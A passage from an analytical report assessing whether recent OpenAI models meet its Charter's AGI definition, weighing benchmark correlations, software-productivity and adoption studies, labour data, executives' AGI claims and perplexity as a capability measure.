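The average explained 77.1% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. This gap equals the difference of 0.037 in mean squared error, because each benchmark is scaled to a variance of 1. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the error by about a sixth. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

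These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method gave almost the same gain, 0.036. But with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, the three factors did worse than the average by 0.23 and 0.18, about five or six times the size of the gain.

Zhu trusts the linear results more because the tree methods made larger errors even with the simple average, and got worse when they had to handle three factors with only 96 configurations. That explanation is reasonable, but the plan didn't specify a method, and Zhu reported ridge regression partly because it had the lowest error. The result therefore supports the hypothesis less strongly than if Zhu had chosen the method in advance.

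The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, even though it is supposed to represent general ability. Zhu notes that the factor's exact direction is weakly determined, so it's safer to rely on the overall pattern than on the identity of any one factor.

### How both results can be true

Suppose models A and B have the same average across 11 tests, but A scores higher on tool use and B scores higher on factual knowledge. Someone who sees only the averages has to predict the same GDPval score for both, while someone who sees the score on each test might predict a higher one for A. If such guesses are right slightly more often than not, the average prediction error falls.

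This doesn't require a special ability for paid work. The advantage in tool use may show up on several tests, only some of which are related to jobs. To count as a factor, a pattern must also stand out from random data, which is hard with 96 configurations, so a weak pattern can improve predictions without counting as a factor.

With ridge regression, using three factors also reduced the error for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the four economic ones. This result supports publishing scores on different benchmarks separately, as Zhu recommends, but not the idea that work benchmarks measure something the others can't.

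### Tests for particular occupations

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tests written for an occupation predict GDPval scores for that occupation better than general benchmarks do. The researchers built 43 such tests, each with 50 questions. A language model played a worker in the occupation and wrote the questions as requests that would save time on the job. Another model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable, and a language model also judged the answers.

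Across ten models, the rank correlation between the new occupational tests and GDPval averaged 0.67. The occupational tests matched or beat general benchmarks in most comparisons, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This hints that tests of a particular job measure something that general tests miss. But with only ten models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

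Wan and colleagues also set an easier standard than Zhu, because they compared their tests with one general benchmark at a time, while Zhu used an average of 11 such benchmarks. A test of legal work might predict performance on GDPval's legal tasks better than a science exam does and still add no predictive power to a broad average.

A stronger argument for their approach is its lower cost. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's cost at least $500,000. They concede that GDPval's data are better, because its tasks require more tool use and finished products, such as a legal brief rather than just the research for one.

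### What the correlations can't show

A correlation shows whether models rank in the same order on two tests, but not whether any of them is good enough to match a human expert. Suppose three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a science exam, and professionals who compare their work with an expert's prefer the models' work 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The correlation is perfect, yet all three models usually lose to the expert. It would also be perfect if the preference rates were 60%, 70% and 80%, when all three would usually beat the expert.

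Zhu's analysis can't distinguish these cases, because it starts by setting every benchmark's mean score to 0. The data also don't include any real output, such as accounts that a firm filed or software that customers used. Zhu says the results don't show whether high scores predict performance on realistic professional tasks outside the leaderboard.

How much AI could help with work can differ greatly from how much people use it. Wan and colleagues estimated through simulations that models could save workers at least a quarter of their time on 7,159 kinds of task, but people made little or no use of Claude for 79.4% of them.

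### What the missing GDPval score costs readers

Leaving out GDPval probably loses little information for ranking models. Zhu's three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval ratings. The predictors included the three other economic tests, and Zhu didn't try hiding all four at once. But OpenAI also published other work benchmarks when it left out GDPval, so Zhu's test is a fair but rough comparison.

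Predictions that are accurate on average can still be wrong for a particular model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models whose GDPval ratings fell furthest below Zhu's predictions. Astra may be another case, since Artificial Analysis rated it well below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, although the two models scored nearly the same on the Intelligence Index.

Developers also know a score before they decide whether to publish it. If they tend to leave out disappointing scores, readers who predict the missing ones will overestimate the model. Zhu's 88% comes from scores that an independent firm published for many companies' models, so it doesn't account for this selection.

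Losing the comparison with people matters more for a claim about AGI, because the Charter definition requires that comparison and Elo ratings don't provide it. Outsiders could try to estimate Astra's win-or-tie rate from those of older models, but they would be extrapolating to a new model.

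## Do high scores show up as work done in the economy?

A test of paid work ends when a grader scores the result. In a firm, somebody still has to check the result, fit it in with other people's work, send it to a customer and answer for it if it is wrong. Economic data cover those later steps, so they might settle questions about AGI that benchmarks can't. But they measure several different things. Suppose insurers start buying an AI system that drafts replies to claims:

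- *Ability in a test* is how well the system drafts replies to a sample of past claims.
- *Ability in a workplace* is how much more a claims office gets done, at the same quality, when its staff use the system on live claims.
- *Adoption* is how many insurers use the system, and for how much of their work.
- *Replacement of labour* is how much less work insurers pay people to do because of it.

The Charter defines AGI by ability, so neither low adoption nor mass replacement of workers would settle whether AI meets the definition. Economic data are most useful for checking whether high test scores lead to more finished work in places that already use AI heavily.

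Most of the available data also predate GPT-6 Astra. They can show what followed from earlier models' scores, such as GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval in April 2026, but not yet what Astra has done.

### More code, fewer releases

Programmers took up AI early, and their tools record almost every step of their work, so software offers the best evidence on AI's ability in a workplace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, batches of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and put no limit on spending for AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

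In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains since adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

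The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the total. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

The extra code also needed reviewing. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that AI took over some of the checking without a sudden loss of quality. That measure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Elsewhere, the survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges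 and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume.

Developers who use AI tools write far more code, but the increase in the software they release is much smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With every generation of tool included, AI users wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more *commits* (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

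Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates the gap. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fair figure to compare with 30%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or customers haven't found them. They also can't see software that companies build for themselves, and there may be a lot of it. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against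 buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI.

To explain why so much code leads to so few releases, Demirer and colleagues use a *weak-link* model, in which AI-made code is of little use without human effort at the next stage. A simplified version with equal weights is

output = ((code^ρ + effort^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers' estimate of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. If code and effort both start at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the code doubled and people also got twice as much done at the later stage, output would double.

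Software development includes reviewing code and deciding what to release, as well as writing code. A system that leaves review and release decisions to people outperforms them at only one stage of the job, however much code it writes.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% of US businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the latest six surveys.

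Older figures aren't comparable with newer ones because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about "any of its business functions". The recorded share of the largest firms using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and the broader question probably accounts for much of the increase. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order, and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence", which may affect the answers.

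Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because their respondents differ. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. McKinsey's results appear in *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a poll of graduates of a Goldman Sachs small-business programme.

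| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | US businesses with employees | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | US businesses with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of its programme | 86% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Nearly 90% |

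Each of these surveys counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI only slightly. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

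Individual use has also grown large. In December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them with paid subscriptions, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). But adoption is a poor guide to how much of a job a technology can do, since almost every office uses spelling checkers and nobody thinks they are generally intelligent.

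### Earnings and jobs

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to it. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations had moved beyond trials. Yotzov and colleagues report that nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over three years. Fortune (2026) reported in August that even OpenAI's research had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee.

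Flat company earnings are weak evidence about what AI can do. Managers can't easily tell how much of their profit comes from AI, and competition can make firms pass the benefit on to customers. If AI cuts costs at every law firm in a city, fees may fall until profits return to their earlier level, even though AI is doing much more of the work.

The executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. These effects would be small for a technology that outperformed people at most work, so the executives either doubt that AI does or expect their firms to be very slow to use it. Even these forecasts may be too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026.

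Payroll records don't depend on managers' impressions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

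Google economists blamed the gap on interest rates, Fortune reported in June 2026. When borrowing gets more expensive, firms often cut hiring first, which hurts people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for exposure to rising interest rates and when they leave out technology firms. The gap also grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, well after rates had peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

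Interest rates alone therefore don't seem to explain the 19% gap, but AI may not explain all of it either. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive patterns, not causal estimates.

Even if AI caused all of these job losses, the pattern would fit a system well short of the Charter definition. The losses appear mainly in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment has grown among experienced workers who rely on knowledge gained through practice. If firms were already using AI that outperformed people at most work, we would expect employment to be falling among experienced workers too.

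### OpenAI's study of benchmark gains and use

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI published its study of GDPval gains and business use. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active business user rose to 3.5 times their earlier level for its large reasoning models and to 1.4 times for all its models. The large models' share of requests therefore rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level.

Across 19 kinds of department, OpenAI found a correlation of 0.34 between GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval and growth in the large models' share of requests. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast use but don't account for everything that influences it.

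That wording is suitably cautious. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

If the link is real, it suggests that GDPval picks up improvements that customers notice. It doesn't show that the improvements caused the growth, because departments that suit AI well might see both. Requests also don't measure finished work, since a user who needs four attempts to get a usable spreadsheet sends more requests than one who needs only one. The study compares one model with its predecessor and the use of some models with the use of others, so it contains no comparison with people and no data on what firms produced or whom they employed.

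### Slow adoption or overstated ability?

AI can score highly and still have modest economic effects if it has the ability but firms are slow to use it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) takes this view, arguing that innovation is outpacing adoption and that earlier general-purpose technologies, from steam engines to semiconductors, brought the biggest gains when people put them to everyday use at scale. He and colleagues mention a similar delay with computers, which raised productivity only in firms that also reorganised their work and taught new skills.

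Several findings support this explanation. An executive who uses AI for an hour and a half a week is unlikely to reach the limits of what it can do. At the software company, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with experience. The average gain was 44% in newer code repositories and a statistically insignificant 12% in old ones. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts when they used AI across many functions and invested in their operations. After controlling for those factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. We would expect this pattern if firms have to reorganise before AI can replace anyone.

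The tests may also overstate what AI can do in a job, because they leave out parts that AI does badly, such as coordinating with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. If so, the gains are missing because AI can do less of the job than the scores suggest, not because the gains take time to appear.

The best evidence for this view comes from places where slow adoption is a poor explanation for the gap between scores and work done. OpenAI's researchers, for example, have early access, expert knowledge and huge budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The improvement is fast, but a system that fails at more than half of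 such tasks does not yet outperform the people who would otherwise do them. The Remote Labor Index also supports this view, since AI systems complete few of its projects to an acceptable standard.

The need for a human to take responsibility for an AI system's work is harder to classify as either a missing ability or an obstacle to adoption. A manager may check the work because it contains errors that only an experienced person would spot, in which case the system lacks an ability the job requires. But if the work is reliable and the manager checks it because the law or an insurer demands a human signature, the check is an obstacle to adoption.

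The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Slow adoption probably matters most in the many firms that barely use AI. In software, where AI is heavily used, human work at later stages seems to hold back much of the gain.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that reaching some level of ability won't set off sudden economic effects, because adoption is slow. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosion nobody could dispute and whose impact was immediate. People would keep arguing about whether a system was AGI, and industries would still need a long time to build products around it and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see little reason for businesses and governments to act differently if AGI is announced.

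Brockman might accept part of this argument, since he also said that AGI has no sharp threshold. But it counts against his claim that an era has begun, because it implies that very little changes on the day a company reaches AGI.

One reply is that the length of the delay depends on the technology. Adoption is slow largely because companies have to connect software, rewrite procedures and train staff, and a system that outperformed people at most work would presumably be good at those tasks too. The software company doubled its count of pull requests in ten months, although it was unusually keen and counted only one kind of output. Crossing a threshold can also matter before the effects are visible. Once ability is no longer the main obstacle, the pace of change depends on prices, laws and managers' decisions, and a government that knew this point had been reached would have reason to prepare.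 Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to expect a jump in the statistics after an announcement, but they don't show that asking whether a system meets the Charter definition is pointless.

### An observation that would tell them apart

The most informative figure would be how many human hours go into each piece of finished, acceptable work at firms that have used AI heavily for a long time. It would have to include time spent checking, correcting and coordinating.

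Suppose a claims office needed 100 hours for a batch of claims: 60 for drafting, 25 for checking and 15 for coordination. With AI, drafting takes 5 hours, but checking rises to 40 because staff must read unfamiliar drafts closely. The total is now 60 hours. If the total falls to 20 over the next two years as the office reorganises, with no more errors than before, the AI was already capable and adoption was lagging. If the total stays near 60 while benchmark scores keep rising, the tests were measuring something the office couldn't use.

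Better models could also bring the total down, so some offices would have to keep the same model throughout. Otherwise, the two causes are very hard to separate. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each new model on the software company's output, and as a check they added an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

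Finding out whether staff need to check the system's drafts would take a separate trial. An office could pick claims at random, have staff approve the drafts for those claims without reading them, and have experts look for errors before anything reached a customer. If the unread drafts were as good as the ones staff had checked, staff would be checking only out of habit or because the law required it, and the system would be better at the job than one would guess from the office's procedures.

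Successful new firms would be another sign that AI can do the work. If AI can handle insurance claims and established insurers are merely slow to adopt it, a start-up with a handful of employees should be able to handle claims at a much lower price and take their customers. Early evidence from app marketplaces hints against this, since many new apps appeared but total use of new apps didn't grow. However, customers can be slow to switch.

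Astra went on sale in September 2026. The software company took ten months to reach its target. If other firms take as long, similar figures for Astra are unlikely before the summer of 2027.

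## How do executives' statements compare with published results?

AI executives were predicting, announcing and playing down AGI long before anyone could look for Astra's effects in economic data. They have rarely given a definition or a test with their claims.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his position most often. In January 2025 he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). By that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* quotes both remarks. In August, Heath (2026) reported in TIME's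 *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* that Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that he would call AGI.

In the spring of 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, according to R&D World. On 7 September he posted that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release.

The heads of OpenAI's main rivals have mostly made forecasts. Goldman reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told reporters the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", which he said could arrive by 2027. He still uses that phrase in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Changing the name avoids some arguments about what AGI means, but someone would still have to decide which results show that powerful AI exists.

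In the table, "none reported" means that the published accounts of the remark give no definition or evidence.

| Date | Statement | Definition used | Evidence offered | Published by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman: "confident we know how to build AGI" | None reported | None reported | GDPval did not exist yet |
| By August 2025 | Hassabis: "on the cusp" of AGI | None reported | None reported | GDPval did not exist yet |
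| By August 2025 | Amodei: "powerful AI" could come by 2027 | His own term | None reported | GDPval did not exist yet |
| Early 2026 | Altman: "basically have built AGI" | None; later "spiritual" | None reported | GPT-5.2: 70.9% on GDPval |
| Spring 2026 | Huang: AGI is already here | An agent builds an app briefly worth $1 billion | None reported | GPT-5.2: 70.9% on GDPval |
| April 2026 | Brockman: "70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Stories about an engineer and a physicist | GPT-5.5: 84.9% on GDPval, in the same month |
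| August 2026 | Altman: an internal AGI by the end of the year | Whatever he would call AGI | None reported | Best system on the Remote Labor Index: 16.1% |
| By early September 2026 | Altman: AGI is "sort of" here, or "close, at least" | None; he calls the term "very poorly defined" | What "many people" would say of current models | Best system on the Remote Labor Index: 16.1% |
| 4 September 2026 | Brockman: "we're there" (date uncertain) | None reported | None reported | Astra's launch results |
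| 7 September 2026 | Huang: "AGI has arrived" | None | Astra's release | Astra's launch results |
| 1 December 2026 | Altman: the next models will be the "smartest thing humanity knows of" | No mention of AGI | None reported | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam |

The date of Brockman's remark "For me personally, I do think we're there" is uncertain. AGI Society attributes it to his interview with the newsletter Stratechery, while Asianet Newsable places it at the Astra briefing. Thompson (2026) writes in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he and Brockman recorded their interview before the announcement. If the remark comes from that interview, Brockman had made up his mind before outsiders could see any of Astra's results, though he had presumably seen them himself.

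### A post about one benchmark

On the day of the launch, Brockman also posted that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated", as Information Age shows. This claim fits the published result well because ARC Prize, the test's owner, reported a score of 99.9%, although Astra scored only 62.7% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize had warned that saturation would not prove AGI, but his post was only about this benchmark.

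Altman made another fairly specific claim on 29 September, when he told developers, "We now have an AI research intern". Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, describes this as a goal that OpenAI had set itself. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is clear enough to test, but the 46% success rate that OpenAI later estimated for October covers tasks of two to four hours, so it doesn't show how often the system completes the longer tasks in the definition. Even if the claim is true, a system that works under human direction falls well short of the "highly autonomous" systems in the Charter.

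### "70 to 80% there"

Brockman made his April estimate on the Big Technology podcast, where he said he expected AGI "within the next couple years". He said it would still be "jagged", very good at some things and poor at others, but "the floor" would have risen so far that AI could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

GDPval averages scores over a selection of office tasks, whereas Brockman's definition concerns the floor, meaning a system's weakest performance. His "70 to 80%" is therefore not comparable with GDPval results, although the percentages are similar. GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9% on GDPval, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in the same month as his statement. A system can have a high average and a very low floor, like the invented one with an average of 82 and a weakest score of 10. GPT-5.5's 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the floor was still low for computer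 work such as animation and 3D design.

Brockman also did not say what 100% would be. His evidence consisted of examples. One engineer on his team had been unable to get AI to help with difficult systems programming. He then gave a newer model a design document and got back a finished program that the model had tested and improved. A physicist gave a model a problem he had worked on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. These examples show what AI can do at its best, but a claim about the floor of its ability needs evidence from the tasks it does worst.

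In the same conversation, recorded in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the debate about how far text models can go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". He also said OpenAI was moving on from benchmarks and needed feedback from real use to develop the technology further. Yet when OpenAI launched Astra five months later, it supported the model mainly with benchmark scores.

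Brockman's April definition is also easier to meet than the Charter's. It leaves out physical work and requires AI only to be able to do the tasks, not to do them better than people. Someone could therefore accept that Astra is AGI under the April definition and still deny that it meets the Charter's. But Brockman doesn't appear to have said in September that he was still using the April definition.

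Huang's first definition is further from the Charter. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". One success would be enough, so agents could meet this standard even if nearly all of them failed. If 100,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making such an app, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and about 99,990 would fail.

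Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Although hardly any individual could build Nvidia, a large group of people did. If agents outperformed people at most of the jobs in a chip company, 100,000 of them ought to have some chance. His concession therefore suggests that he wasn't claiming AGI in the Charter's sense.

### An internal system that nobody else can test

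Altman gave no result to support his forecast to TIME. Outsiders would have trouble checking it even if it came true, because the system would be internal and the standard is what he himself would call AGI. To fulfil the forecast, he only has to decide that some unreleased model qualifies.

Altman doesn't appear to have said yet that AGI has arrived. OpenAI has since disclosed work by a more capable model than Astra, the internal model behind its proposed Navier–Stokes solution, but Altman has not publicly called it AGI. On 1 December he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing that humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports this and his prediction that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, but no claim that AGI has arrived.

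Huang did not define AGI in his second statement either. He did point to a product that outsiders can test, but AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had specified a test or a threshold.

### What depended on the word

Until recently, Microsoft could have lost a great deal from a formal declaration of AGI. It had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Goldman describes a clause in their agreement that would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology if the board of OpenAI's nonprofit declared AGI. OpenAI would therefore have benefited from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. By August 2025, Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

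The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to worry about measurement. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate a later declaration of AGI. Their worry makes sense, because once a company publishes a scale, outsiders can use it to dispute the company's announcement.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed on an expert panel that would act only after a formal declaration, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have made. In April 2026 the companies stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

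Brockman referred to this change in September, when he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had also used the word "spiritual" when he withdrew his claim to Forbes. Under the old clause, a formal declaration could have started a legal fight over access to OpenAI's technology. Now an executive can say that AGI is here without triggering anything in the contract. The change removed one of OpenAI's motives for making the claim, but also much of Microsoft's reason to challenge it.

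Siegler thinks OpenAI is partly to blame for how loaded the term became, and found the announcement disappointingly flippant. He expected every headline to suggest the world was about to change overnight, when it wasn't, and thought this would distract from the model's real progress.

### Who gains from the word?

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agrees with Altman's description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". But he told Information Age that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. When Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, the company was reportedly seeking another $100 billion, which would have valued it at $830 billion, according to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*. By September it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia supplies AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang also gains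 when people believe AI is advancing quickly.

When Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. He thought it was smarter for companies to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors".

Both suspicions are plausible, but together they can explain almost anything an AI executive says, so we can't tell which statement is false from a commercial motive. The motive is only a reason to want an outside check. ARC Prize checked Brockman's post about its benchmark, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the claim "we're there".

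### Critics and supporters

Gary Marcus made his fullest case against such claims in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, before Astra existed. He called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from the *Eliza effect*, people's tendency to credit a program with human-like abilities because it talks like a person. He argued that models often fail on things unlike their training material, a problem he first wrote about in 1998. His examples included systems that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when he asked for three.

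Those examples may be out of date, but the general objection is still sound, because an impressive conversation is weak evidence of how a model will handle unusual work. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score partly answers it, because the games were unfamiliar. Marcus also argued that the gains from more data and computing power were fading, and cited disappointing models such as GPT-5. This argument has held up less well, because OpenAI's models improved rapidly in 2026. When Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

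Marcus also doubts whether AGI is the right goal. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. If he is right, some of the most useful AI will never count towards AGI under any definition that requires breadth.

Walsh said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities. That is a much stricter standard than the Charter's "most" or Brockman's computer tasks, so Walsh and Brockman could both be right. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions themselves. She told Information Age that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the Charter puts productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She also questioned OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans,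 smarter at what, and with which tools.

By contrast, the novelist Robin Sloan thinks even critics of the industry should accept that AGI is here. In *Winter Garden*, he imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to a group of OpenAI researchers in 2020, just after they had published a paper on an early language model. He has "no doubt" that they would call it AGI, and asks why they don't say so today.

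His thought experiment is good evidence that people's standards have risen, but weaker evidence that the old standard was right. The researchers would be reacting to a first demonstration, when the Eliza effect is probably strongest. After a month of using the models at work, they might find failures that changed their minds. They would also be judging by their own idea of AGI in 2020. OpenAI's Charter was already two years old by then, and a conversation with a laptop wouldn't show whether the model met the Charter's standard of outperforming people at most paid work.

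Altman takes a position between the two camps. On the Sources podcast, before Brockman's announcement, he said many people would look at current models and conclude that AGI has arrived, but that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. If progress is continuous, OpenAI needs a way to measure how far a model has advanced.

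### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed such a measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's own figures for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and Brockman built on the essay in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it, alongside other evaluations, to set capability thresholds for the whole industry.

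A language model reads text as *tokens*, short pieces that are often whole words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Its log-perplexity is about 0.80 and its perplexity about 2.2, so it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

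OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Ability that OpenAI links to it | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
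| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Not yet reached | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified | About 50% |

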